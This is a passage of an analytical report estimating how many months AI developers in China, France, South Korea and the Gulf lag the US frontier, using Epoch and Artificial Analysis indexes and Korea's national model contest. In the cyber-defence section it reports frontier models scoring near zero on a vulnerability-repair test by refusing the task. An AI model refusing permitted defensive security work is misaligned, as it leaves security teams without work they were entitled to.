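The AAII is mostly in English. Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately, with about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages, including Hindi, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Those results do not affect the main score, so Sarvam's work on Indian languages adds little to it. A lag measured in English may overstate how much worse off a Hindi speaker would be with an Indian model, though it is unclear by how much, since American models can handle Hindi too.

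AI models also do some of the grading. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis picks judges from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models. It mixes the three to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family, but the panel includes no third-tier model. Nobody knows whether this lowers the scores of models from Mistral or a Korean developer.

Epoch's data can omit the frontier, because laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models and Epoch can score only models with enough published results. Its September data do not include Anthropic's Mythos, although selected organisations had been using it since the spring. If Mythos was better than anything Epoch scored, every follower's lag was longer than the ECI figure.

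The lag also depends on which date is used for each model. Epoch lists o3 as published in December 2024 but released in April 2025. Counting from the announcement gives a lag four months longer than counting from the day customers could use the model. Followers' dates can be just as ambiguous. For example, Mistral previewed Large 4 several weeks before it posted the weights.

### Revisions to the indexes

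Epoch recalculates the whole ECI whenever it adds results, so old scores change. In the May data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a gap of 7.8 points. By September the same models scored 161.7 and 151.0, a gap of 10.7. The slope lag grew by two and a half months, although neither model had changed. Comparing one country's May figure with another's September figure could easily produce an error that large.

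Changes between versions of the AAII are larger. Motif 3, a Korean model, scored 47 in August 2026, and Mistral Large 4 scored 38 in October. These scores come from different versions of the index, so they cannot be compared directly.

The August score comes from version 4.1 or 4.1.1. It hardly matters which, because Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the switch on 6 August changed most models' scores by less than a point. Claude Opus 5 led at the time with 63.

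Large 4's October score of 38 must come from version 4.3.2 of the index, which was in use until Artificial Analysis launched version 5 on 27 October. Large 4 scores 26 on version 5.0.1, which is 12 points lower. The update from 5.0 to 5.0.1 could have lowered the score by at most 10 points, because it regraded only CritPt, a test that counts for 10% of the index.

Between August and October, Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench 4.0 to its index. Together they made up 40% of the version on which Large 4 scored 38, but none of them counted towards Motif's 47, so the two scores do not show which model is better.

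A new version of an index can lower a model's score. Mistral Small 4 scored 20 on a version 4 index in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4* and scores 4 on version 5.0.1. A new version can also hide progress. A chart from April 2026, when version 4.0 was in use, showed South Korea at 32, France at 27, the UAE at 24 and India at 18, against 57 for the United States. France's later score of 26 on the newer version reflects progress despite being close to its earlier score, since Mistral Medium 3.5, which came out at the end of April, scores only 5 on that version.

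### The countries on one scale

The ECI is the better index for converting a country's score into a lag in months, because it keeps older frontier models on the same scale. The table uses Epoch's data from 1 September 2026 and shows the highest-scoring model from each country.

| Country | Model and release date | ECI (90% interval) | Backward lag at release | Slope lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
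| United States | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | None | None |
| China | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4 months | 4 months |
| France | Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | 16 months | 16 months |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 111.7 (103.6–118.6) | 18 months | 29 months |
| South Korea | No model in the data | – | – | – |
| Japan | No model in the data | – | – | – |
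| India | No model in the data | – | – | – |

China's four-month lag is consistent with thezvi's judgement that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind. France's lag was about a year longer than China's, and it is still five months longer if we compare the top of Mistral's interval with the bottom of Kimi's.

The UAE row is weak evidence of the country's position in 2026, because Epoch's data contain no Falcon models later than May 2024, though the Technology Innovation Institute has released newer ones. The slope method also overstates Falcon-180B's lag. The model was 14.5 points behind GPT-4, which is 29 months at the older pace of 6 points a year. But in an earlier version of Epoch AI's index that goes back further, GPT-3.5 reached Falcon's level in March 2022, only 18 months before Falcon did. The estimates differ because GPT-4 was a sudden jump, and a straight line fitted to the models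 that came after it cannot describe the period before it.

Mistral Large 4 came out too late for the September data. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of Artificial Analysis's AAII with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model with 46, and the best Chinese models with released weights scored 32. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on version 5.0.1, which differs from version 5 only in the regrading of CritPt. This put France 32 points behind the United States, 20 behind China, and 6 behind the best Chinese models with released weights.

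Those gaps cannot be converted into months. The site Globaia notes that only the newest models have version 5 scores, so Globaia stopped using the AAII to chart progress since 2023 and switched to the ECI. Without scores for older American models, one cannot tell when the frontier passed 26 or how many points it gains in a year. To address this, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5. Like the ECI, it uses item response theory to put models from different periods on one scale. Artificial Analysis uses it to compare countries on *AI 트렌드*, a Korean-language page of charts.

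## Europe and South Korea: measured performance

Mistral's best model was 16 months behind the frontier in April 2026, and there was no estimate of the lag in months for any Korean model. France and South Korea have both produced much stronger models since. Mistral released Large 4 in October. Four South Korean teams submitted new models to the national contest in August, and Motif Technologies had the best AAII result but came last overall. Its Motif 3 and Mistral's Large 4 each have a claim to be the best model from outside the United States and China.

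### Mistral's record before Large 4

Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. That December the company released Mixtral 8x7B, which by Mistral's own figures matched GPT-3.5 on most standard tests, a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5. In February 2024 Mistral Large scored 81.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Large 2 scored 84% that July, still below the 86.4% OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 in March 2023, 16 months earlier.

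One public test is weak evidence, and Mistral said at the time that Large 2 was level with the leading models on code. But its reasoning models showed a similar lag. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and Mistral released its first reasoning model, Magistral, nine months later. Mistral first came roughly level with the finished o1 on Epoch AI's scale in April 2026, with Medium 3.5.

Mistral's lag therefore seems to have stayed at a year or more from 2023 to the spring of 2026. Keeping it from growing became harder in 2024, when the frontier began advancing nearly twice as fast. The faster pace also meant that the same lag in months was a much bigger gap in capability by 2026. A report from May 2026 put Europe only 6 to 12 months behind, but that estimate was based on a 2025 model and is now out of date.

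### What Mistral claims for Large 4

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion at a time. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which most of the parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few experts for each token. Each token passes through 4 of the 128 experts plus one that all tokens share, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), whose title uses Mistral's nickname for the model. Large 4 therefore needs much less computation than its size suggests, but the server must still hold every expert in memory. The standard download is about 1.06 terabytes, according to the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, so a company that wants to run Large 4 privately needs a server with several high-end chips.

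In its October preview, Mistral described Large 4 as competitive with the strongest open models in the world and far ahead of any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. Three weeks later, Mistral called the released version the best open-weight model for coding. One piece of evidence was FrontierCode 2.0, on which Large 4 scored 19.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 19.3%. The test has 132 tasks, so the 0.4-point difference equals about half a task.

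Artificial Analysis had run the same test with its own software two days earlier. In that run, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 17 October scored 28% at its highest effort setting. Mistral's chart gives neither a version date nor an effort setting for DeepSeek. Whatever the reason, the two DeepSeek scores differ by nearly nine points, more than twenty times Mistral's lead.

Large 4's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also small. It scored 41% on the test's 66 tasks, and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 40%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% when Artificial Analysis tested it, but it is not in Mistral's comparison because Moonshot had not released its weights.

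Mistral's preview version scored 49.8% on the Coding Agent Index, another Artificial Analysis composite. That is exactly the average of its results on three tests: 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench. The released version scored 13 points higher on Terminal-Bench but only 48% overall. If the index still gave the three tests equal weight, the released version must have averaged only about 52% on the other two, down from about 61%. Artificial Analysis tested the preview privately before launching the testing software, so the software may have changed between the two evaluations. If it didn't, Mistral's extra training improved command-line work at the expense of other coding.

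Human judges rated Large 4 more favourably. In blind comparisons by the data company Surge, graders preferred its code to GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's on 64% of prompts, and to DeepSeek's on 56%. But they preferred Claude Opus 5.5's answers to Large 4's 78% of the time. Mistral commissioned a similar evaluation of the preview from the same company. The results support Mistral's claim that Large 4 is among the best open coding models, but also suggest a large gap to the frontier in coding, its strongest subject.

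Cyber-defence is the other speciality. According to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), Mensch said that Large 4 beats comparable Chinese models on some measures, especially cybersecurity, and that this disproves the view that Europe cannot compete. On one test, in which a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it, the preview scored 82%, more than any other model. Mistral also reported that the preview ranked among the top five models on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which includes that test.

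However, Mistral acknowledges that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero on the repair test because they refused the task. Maier concludes that the result partly measures how often models refuse. A security team may well prefer a model that does the work to a more capable one that refuses. But because of those refusals, the result cannot show how far Mistral trails the American laboratories in skill.

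Chinese open models do attempt these tasks, so they are a fairer comparison. In the chart Mistral published with the weights, Large 4 scored 51% on the Cyber Index, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. The result is good, but it contradicts the summary at the top of the same announcement, which ranks Large 4 first among open models in defensive security.

### What independent testers found

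Artificial Analysis gave the Large 4 preview 38 on version 4.3.2 of the AAII. 商傳媒 reported that this tied it with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and ranked it 64th of 225 models. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) lists Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek as the companies with better open models. On the earlier version 4.3, Artificial Analysis had given 42 to GLM-5.3 Flash, 40 to Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and 36 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Large 4's score would have put it in the middle of that group, well below the American leaders' 53.

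In version 5, the preview dropped to 25 while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, so the gap between them grew from 20 points to 33. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), twelve models with released or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points. Among models whose weights were already public, the best went from 12 points behind the leader to 26 behind. Large 4 therefore kept roughly the same place among open models, but all of them fell further behind the frontier.

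The new version also undermines Mistral's claim to be far ahead of American open models. The preview tied with Meta's Muse Spark Open, and the finished Large 4 scores 26, one point higher. Mistral leads Meta's model 41% to 6% on Terminal-Bench, so the claim holds for that kind of coding but not for general capability.

Mistral's account differs from the independent one mostly because they compare different things, and only a little because the numbers are disputed. Mistral compares Large 4 with open models, sometimes only Western ones, in the subjects it trained hardest for. Coding makes up a quarter of version 5 of the AAII. The rest includes very hard general questions and science, where most open models scored under 10% on a test of research tasks. A bank choosing a coding model to run on its own machines may reasonably use Mistral's comparison, but the general index is better evidence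 of how far Europe trails the frontier.

The most telling comparison on that index may be with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, which scored 36, ten points above Large 4 and higher than every open model with released weights. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the Large 4 preview's running cost its biggest weakness. The released version uses 47% fewer tokens than GLM-5.3 on coding tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting still scores higher on the AAII as a whole and costs less.

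Mistral has nevertheless improved quickly. On version 5.0.1, Medium 3.5 scores 5 and Large 4 scores 26, a gain of 21 points in six months on the same tests. The frontier also advanced during those months, but probably not by enough to cancel that gain, so Mistral's lag is likely shorter than the 16 months it was in April. Without an ECI score for Large 4, it is unclear how much shorter.

### Other European models

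No other European developer comes close to Mistral in scale. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a fully open model trained on text in more than a thousand languages. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters. Soofi, a German research consortium with funding from the federal economics ministry, set out to train an open model of about 100 billion parameters. Neither project seems to have a current AAII or ECI score that would allow a comparison with Large 4, and neither was an attempt to catch up with the frontier.

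Aleph Alpha once looked like a German rival to OpenAI, but in 2024 it shifted from building leading general-purpose models to selling software that helps governments and companies use AI. Its deal with Cohere therefore gives German customers a Canadian alternative to American suppliers, but does not give Europe a second contender alongside Mistral. In practice, Europe's gap to the frontier is the gap between Mistral and the leading developers.

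### How South Korea scored its national contest

In June 2025, South Korea set a target for its national contest of 95% of the leading models' performance. On version 4.1.1 of the AAII, the current version in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 63, so 95% would have meant a score of about 60. Motif 3 scored 47, or 75% of the leader's score, and none of the other three teams reached 60% of the leader's score.

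Such percentages depend heavily on the test. *Motif 3*, a page from Opper, which sells access to AI models, lists the model at 33.6 on a later version of the index. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 on version 4.3. If the two scores come from the same version, Motif 3 fell from 75% of Claude's score to 66% without any change to either model. A developer could therefore hit or miss a 95% target because the index's maker replaced a benchmark.

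The contest was meant to eliminate teams until two of the five remained. In January 2026 the ministry removed Naver Cloud, which had reused a component of a Chinese model, and NC AI. It then changed its rules to admit a replacement, which led to complaints of unfairness. The replacement was Motif, a startup with about 30 developers. Motif says it built Motif 3 to its own design in roughly five months (서, 2026, *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*).

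For the second round, in August, the ministry allocated 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessments and 25 to user evaluations. The AAII accounted for 25 of the benchmark points, and tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, accounted for the other 15. The ministry at first published only averages and ranges. It released the teams' totals on 27 August, after Motif objected to the result.

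| Team | Model | AAII v4.1.1 | Final score (of 100) | Final score if the best AAII result had earned all 25 points | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 | 80.3 | Advanced |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 | 80.2 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 | 77.6 | Advanced |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 | 78.9 | Cut |

### Why Motif went out

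Motif had the highest benchmark total of the four teams, 24.6 points, but the lowest scores from experts (27.1) and users (14.1), according to Lee Seung-hyun (2026) in a column for ZDNet Korea. It also came last on the NIA's tests, which, unlike the AAII, covered Korean. Motif scored about 2 points above the average team on benchmarks, nearly 2 below it with experts and 3.5 below it with users, so the scores from ordinary and professional users hurt its total the most.

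Vice minister Ryu Je-myung gave the same explanation in less detail, saying that Motif had outstanding technology but did less well on usability and applicability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large-scale commercial use and its results in mathematics and Korean, LG for reliability and risk management, and Upstage for its work with the web portal Daum and a Korean chipmaker. Some of these achievements depend more on being an established company than on the model, since a 30-person startup does not have a web portal.

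Motif at first accepted the decision but objected nine days later, though it said it would not join the third round (유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). It asked whether the user tests had been blind, since people might favour a famous brand. It also complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the AAII had shrunk to about four points in the official scoring (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

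Motif's precise AAII score was 47.4, and it received a quarter of that, 11.9 of the 25 available points. The ministry seems to have treated 100 as the top of the scale, although the best model in the world scored only 63 and would have earned fewer than 16 points. On that scale, a 16-point difference in AAII scores is worth only four points.

The decision between Motif and LG depended on the ministry's choice of scale, which had nothing to do with how good their models were. If the ministry had given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have come third and LG would have been eliminated, as the table shows. Measuring against the world leader's 63 instead would have narrowed the gap between the two teams to less than a point but left Motif last.

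The ministry's choice can still be defended. Lee Seung-hyun argues that nobody knows what a gap of 16 index points means in practice, so a formula should not magnify it. Scores in the other categories were also close. Only 2.4 points separated the best and worst teams in the expert assessment, which was nominally worth 35, so the teams differed more on the AAII than in the experts' scores. Lee is less comfortable with a panel of ten people deciding those 35 points from written assessments, and would replace impressions of usability with measured success rates on set tasks.

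He also thinks that if the AAII alone had decided the contest, every team would have optimised for it with public money. Motif had bought datasets related to the index. The company denied training specifically to raise its score, and nobody established any wrongdoing.

Artificial Analysis changed the index on 4 September, during this argument, and raised the share of private tests from 20% to 40%. Its co-founder George Cameron said the change had nothing to do with the Korean dispute (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*). The company had been planning version 5 for months and brought some of its changes forward (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The revised index added tests of long office projects and of reading difficult documents, and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that the leading models had largely mastered.

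The change in tests allows a rough check of the suspicion that Motif had tuned its model to the old ones. If it had, Motif 3 should have fallen further than other models when the tests changed, but its drop looks ordinary. It lost 14 points between August and the later score on Opper's page. Over roughly the same changes, Claude Opus 5 lost 12, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 17. The August scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from Willison (2026). Motif 3's weakest result was 5% on the new document-reading test, which is a limitation for a model meant for offices.

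### Did the gap narrow?

When Ryu announced the August results, he said that the gap between the Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round, strengthening South Korea's position as the third AI power. The index supports him only if Motif, which the ministry had just eliminated, is included. In April, a chart based on version 4.0 of the index had South Korea at 32 and the United States at 57, so the best Korean model had 56% of the leader's score. In August, Motif 3 had 75%. Upstage, the best of the three teams that the ministry kept, had 59%, hardly more than the best Korean model in April, and was 26 points behind the leader instead of 25. The comparison is imperfect because the index changed slightly in between.

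Ryu also pointed out that Epoch AI had listed all four as notable models. Epoch had not given any of them an ECI score, so the listing is weak evidence of how good they are.

LG's result is surprising because LG had led the benchmark part of the first round with 84% of the available points. Its AI institute said that it had greatly enlarged its model, which it considered unavoidable if it was to compete with the frontier, and that slower gains at this stage were part of proving the technology. 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*, also report that SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, and by the company's own count improved by an average of 32 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. Yet it scored 12 points less than Motif 3, which has 314 billion parameters, so size was a poor guide to performance in this contest.

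In July, Motif estimated that it was three to five months behind the world's leading models, which was probably optimistic. Its preview version had just scored 44, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the leading American model had already scored 57 in April. By mid-August, the finished Motif 3 had gained three points, while an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro had gained nine. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as Motif 3, scored 52 that same week.

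The ministry's confidence soon faded. On 27 August, nine days after Ryu's announcement, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon asked whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changed every three to six months. Nam reported in September that Bae had also described the system as lagging behind global standards. By October, the government acknowledged that the emergence of Anthropic's Mythos had changed the competition and that the government's original goal had become harder to reach.

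The third evaluation is going ahead, but its two finalists are now due in February 2027 instead of at the end of 2026. Lee reports that the separate 4.7 trillion won frontier programme will begin in March. Bae wants it to tackle cyber threats and previously unsolved problems. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, was unconvinced by the explanation that the world had changed. He said that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the project began, and that South Korea had lacked a strategy.

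His criticism is partly justified. The original target, 95% of the leader's performance, already rose whenever the leader improved, but the ministry underestimated how fast that would happen. It then chose winners partly for usability and commercial reach. These criteria make sense for spreading AI, but they do not select the team most likely to approach the frontier. The new programme at least separates the aim of spreading AI from that of approaching the frontier.

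### Motif 3 against Mistral Large 4

Both claims to be the best model outside the United States and China were justified when they were made. In August, when Mistral's best model was Medium 3.5, the ministry gave the title to Motif 3 for scoring 47 on version 4.1.1. In October, Downing's article gave it to Large 4 for scoring 38 on version 4.3.2. Large 4 is the better model, even though it scored lower on the later version than Motif 3 did on the earlier one.

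The most direct evidence is Opper's figure of 33.6 for Motif 3, which is 4.4 points below Large 4's score. Opper says only that the figure comes from the previous version of the index. The page includes results for two tests that Artificial Analysis added in September, so the figure cannot be the August score relabelled. It may come from version 4.3.2, in which case both models were scored on the same version, or from version 4.2. If it comes from 4.2, which had easier command-line tasks, Motif 3 would probably have scored even lower on the version used for Large 4.

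Motif 3 and Mistral's Large 4 can also be compared through DeepSeek V4 Pro, without relying on Opper. DeepSeek was six points ahead of Motif 3 in August. On version 4.3 it scored 36, and Large 4 scored 38 soon afterwards. This also suggests that Large 4 is better than Motif 3, but it is weaker evidence because the tests changed between the two comparisons.

Large 4 therefore had the better claim from October 2026, though by a modest margin and on tests mostly in English. Motif 3 has less than a third as many parameters, with about 13 billion active at a time against Large 4's 49 billion, so it should be considerably cheaper to run. Its licence is also simpler. *모티프 3, 글로벌 AI 성적표서 한국 기업 '1위'* (이, 2026) reports that Motif released the model under the MIT licence. This lets a cloud company sell access to the model without asking permission, whereas Mistral requires a separate agreement.

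## The Gulf states and India: measured performance

The UAE is much closer to the frontier than the four-and-a-half-year lag implied by Epoch AI's September 2026 data. That figure is based on Falcon-180B, a September 2023 model that is the UAE's best in the data. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes Falcon, has turned to small models, and a university in the same city has since released a large one, two days too late to be included.

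### Falcon's turn to small models

Falcon-180B was about as capable as the leading American open model of its time. Epoch AI gives Falcon an ECI of 111.7 and Meta's Llama 2-70B, released two months earlier, 113.2, though both scores are uncertain by several points. But Falcon had more than twice as many parameters, so it cost much more to run. By December, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B had reached 117.8 and was smaller than either.

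AI in Arabia's *TII's Falcon 3 Family Now Runs Arabic at Inference Costs* says Falcon-180B was too large to run economically outside the biggest data centres. TII's later models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Arabic, suit customers with ordinary hardware. A vocabulary designed mainly for English cuts Arabic words into many small tokens. TII added 32,000 Arabic tokens, which should let Falcon-Arabic read and write the same sentence in fewer steps. TII also trained the model on texts originally written in Arabic instead of translations, according to *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors*.

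In January 2026 TII released three successors, which Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) presents as TII's most advanced Arabic models. They combine Transformer and Mamba layers. Transformer layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts, while Mamba layers carry forward a running summary of fixed size. TechAfrica News' *Abu Dhabi's TII Unveils Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026) reported that the new family led the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of models several times larger.

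The same week, TII released Falcon H1R 7B, a small reasoning model. It scored 88.1% on AIME-24, a set of problems from a school mathematics competition, and can produce up to 1,500 tokens a second on one chip, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. Bernama's *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning* (2026) lists larger models that Falcon H1R beat in many cases, including Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. That is a good result for a 7-billion-parameter model, but Qwen3 32B was a weak rival. It scored 17 on the AAII in April, when GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese model of about the same size, scored 30.

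General indexes don't award points for small size or good Arabic, so TII's lag on them mostly reflects its decision to stop building large models. Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index for the first half of 2026 instead scores models on government-led ownership, whether the developer built the foundation model, depth in the local language and mass deployment. Falcon H1 came first on all four, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia finished ahead of South Korea and France, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. A country can therefore lead a sovereignty index with models that would score poorly on the AAII.

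TII compares Falcon's Arabic results mainly with those of other open models, so it is unclear whether an Arabic speaker would be better off with Falcon than with Claude or Gemini. The stronger argument for Falcon is cost and control, since a bank in Riyadh can run a 7-billion-parameter model privately on a single chip.

### The K2 models

The UAE's attempt to build large general-purpose models has moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. In September 2025, the university and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025) reported the university's claim that the model matched much larger ones in mathematics and science. K2 Think V2, a version with 70 billion parameters, followed in January 2026. MBZUAI built it on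 its own base model and opened the whole process to outsiders, from the pre-training data onwards (MBZUAI, 2026).

K2 Think V2 scored 24 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII). At the end of April, the leader, GPT-5.5, had 60 and the best open models had 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). K2 Think V2 did worst on practical work. LLMBase's *mbzuai Models* lists it at 71.3% on the science test GPQA but only 6.8% on a hard test of command-line tasks. The independent scores did not support Axios's July description of the UAE's models as "top-tier".

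K2 Horizon, which came out on 3 September 2026, is a much more serious attempt. MBZUAI (2026) released six models at once, the smallest with 0.9 billion parameters for watches and glasses, the largest with 375 billion. The large one is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion parameters at a time. MBZUAI calls the family the largest fully open release in history, with weights, code, training data and methods all public. However, the flagship's model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, described the data and training code as still to come. (IFM is the Institute of Foundation Models, the part of the university that builds K2.)

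IFM compares the flagship with several open models and three closed ones, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the three was the frontier model, because Claude Opus 5 had led the AAII since the summer. K2 Horizon equals or beats Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a larger American open model, on every test that IFM reports for both. It does less well against Chinese models, and IFM leaves out one of the least flattering comparisons, with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. That model does appear on the Hugging Face card for IFM's mid-sized model, *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, and the table combines that card with the flagship's.

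| Test (scores in %) | K2 Horizon 375B | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (tau3-Banking) | 34.0 | 48.0 | 34.6 | 37.3 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 70.2 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| Scientific coding (SciCode) | 42.7 | 44.7 | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 32.0 | 33.9 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.3 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 91.1 |
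| Research physics (CritPt) | 8.6 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 16.9 |

The Alibaba model beats K2 Horizon on five of the six tests with a fourteenth of the parameters. IFM's 32-billion-parameter model, the closest competitor to Alibaba's, is much further behind, scoring 36.6% on Terminal-Bench against 79.8% for Alibaba's. Its model card labels it "Stage1", so it may be an early version. Even so, the score is hard to reconcile with MBZUAI's statement that the model is among the most capable of its kind for local use.

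K2 Horizon is less likely to invent answers than GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 23% of the questions correctly, against 40% to 45% for the three closed models. But when it lacked the correct answer, it avoided inventing one 75% of the time, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A ministry that wants a model to search its own documents may value this caution more than general knowledge.

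K2 Horizon ranks below the best French and Korean models on independent scores. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gave it 31, presumably on version 4.3.2, which was still in use. By the end of November, ApX's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B* listed it at 18, presumably on version 5.0.1. The 13-point drop supports that reading, because it is typical of what open models lost when version 5 arrived. Mistral Large 4 scored 38 and 26 on the same two versions, 7 and 8 points more than K2 Horizon. Motif 3 later scored 33.6, which is slightly better than K2 Horizon's 31 if both scores come from the same version.

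### The UAE's lag

On IFM's model card, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 does better than K2 Horizon on 14 of the 17 tests with results for both. Epoch AI gives GLM-5.2 an ECI of 152.7, a level the frontier first reached with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. If K2 Horizon is the weaker model, as the test results suggest, a rough estimate is that it was at least nine and a half months behind the frontier when it came out.

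MiniMax-M3 is a closer match for K2 Horizon. Each model scores higher on five of the ten tests that IFM lists under the AAII's categories. In June, MiniMax-M3 tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44 on version 4.1 of the AAII, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Epoch gives DeepSeek V4 Pro an ECI of 149.7, which the frontier reached with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. On this comparison, K2 Horizon was 13 months behind the frontier.

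The best-supported estimate of the UAE's lag is therefore about 10 to 13 months in September 2026. It relies on results that IFM published about its own model, and a direct ECI score could easily change it by a few months. Results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest a lag nearer 10 months. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 22.3% on the test in November 2025, just behind GPT-5 and Grok 4. K2 Horizon's 32.0% is well above that, so the lag on this test was probably no more than ten months.

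The UAE has also been improving quickly. K2 Think V2 scored 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam in Artificial Analysis's testing, less than a third of the score IFM reports for K2 Horizon, which was released only seven months later. One pair of models does not establish a trend, but the comparison is evidence against the UAE steadily falling further behind the frontier.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the data centres

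*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) reports that Saudi Arabia set up HUMAIN to develop Arabic models that handle text, images and sound, for sale in the region and beyond. Its main language model is ALLaM, which Counterpoint places near the top of its sovereignty index, close to Falcon. Qatar has Fanar, and Counterpoint expected a third version later in 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. Iraq is developing a model with government backing, while Kuwait and Bahrain are still planning theirs.

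None of this shows how far a model trails the frontier. Counterpoint measures who owns, built and uses a model, and a model could do well on all three and still be years behind. Estimating the lag for ALLaM or Fanar would require their scores on tests also run on older American models.

The Gulf's large data centres do not show how far its developers trail the frontier either, because hosting computers and building models are different activities. A country that hosts a data centre supplies land, electricity and cooling, and collects rent or taxes. The customer who trains a model there keeps the weights. A developer can also train a model without owning a data centre, as TII did when it trained its Falcon models on rented Amazon infrastructure.

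Singh and Sengupta, who both work for the consultancy Accenture, offer a formula that helps to explain why the two activities can come apart. They rate a country's data, compute and control over models from 0 to 1:

control over models = 1 − e^(−a × spending on models) + θ × data × compute

The result cannot exceed 1. The constant *a* describes how well the country turns money into capability, and *θ* describes how much data and compute reinforce each other. Because the last term is a product, a country with plenty of compute but little data, or the reverse, gains little from it. For example, a country rated 0.9 for compute and 0.1 for data has a product of 0.09, while one rated 0.5 for each has a product of 0.25, even though both pairs of ratings add up to 1.

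The formula helps organise the argument, but it can't be used as a measurement because nobody has estimated its constants. It also has no separate term for researchers, who may be the scarcest input. IFM has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi, and MBZUAI says this lets it draw on talent from the world's leading AI centres. Those offices probably contributed more to K2 Horizon than any data centre in the Gulf did.

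### The IndiaAI Mission and Sarvam

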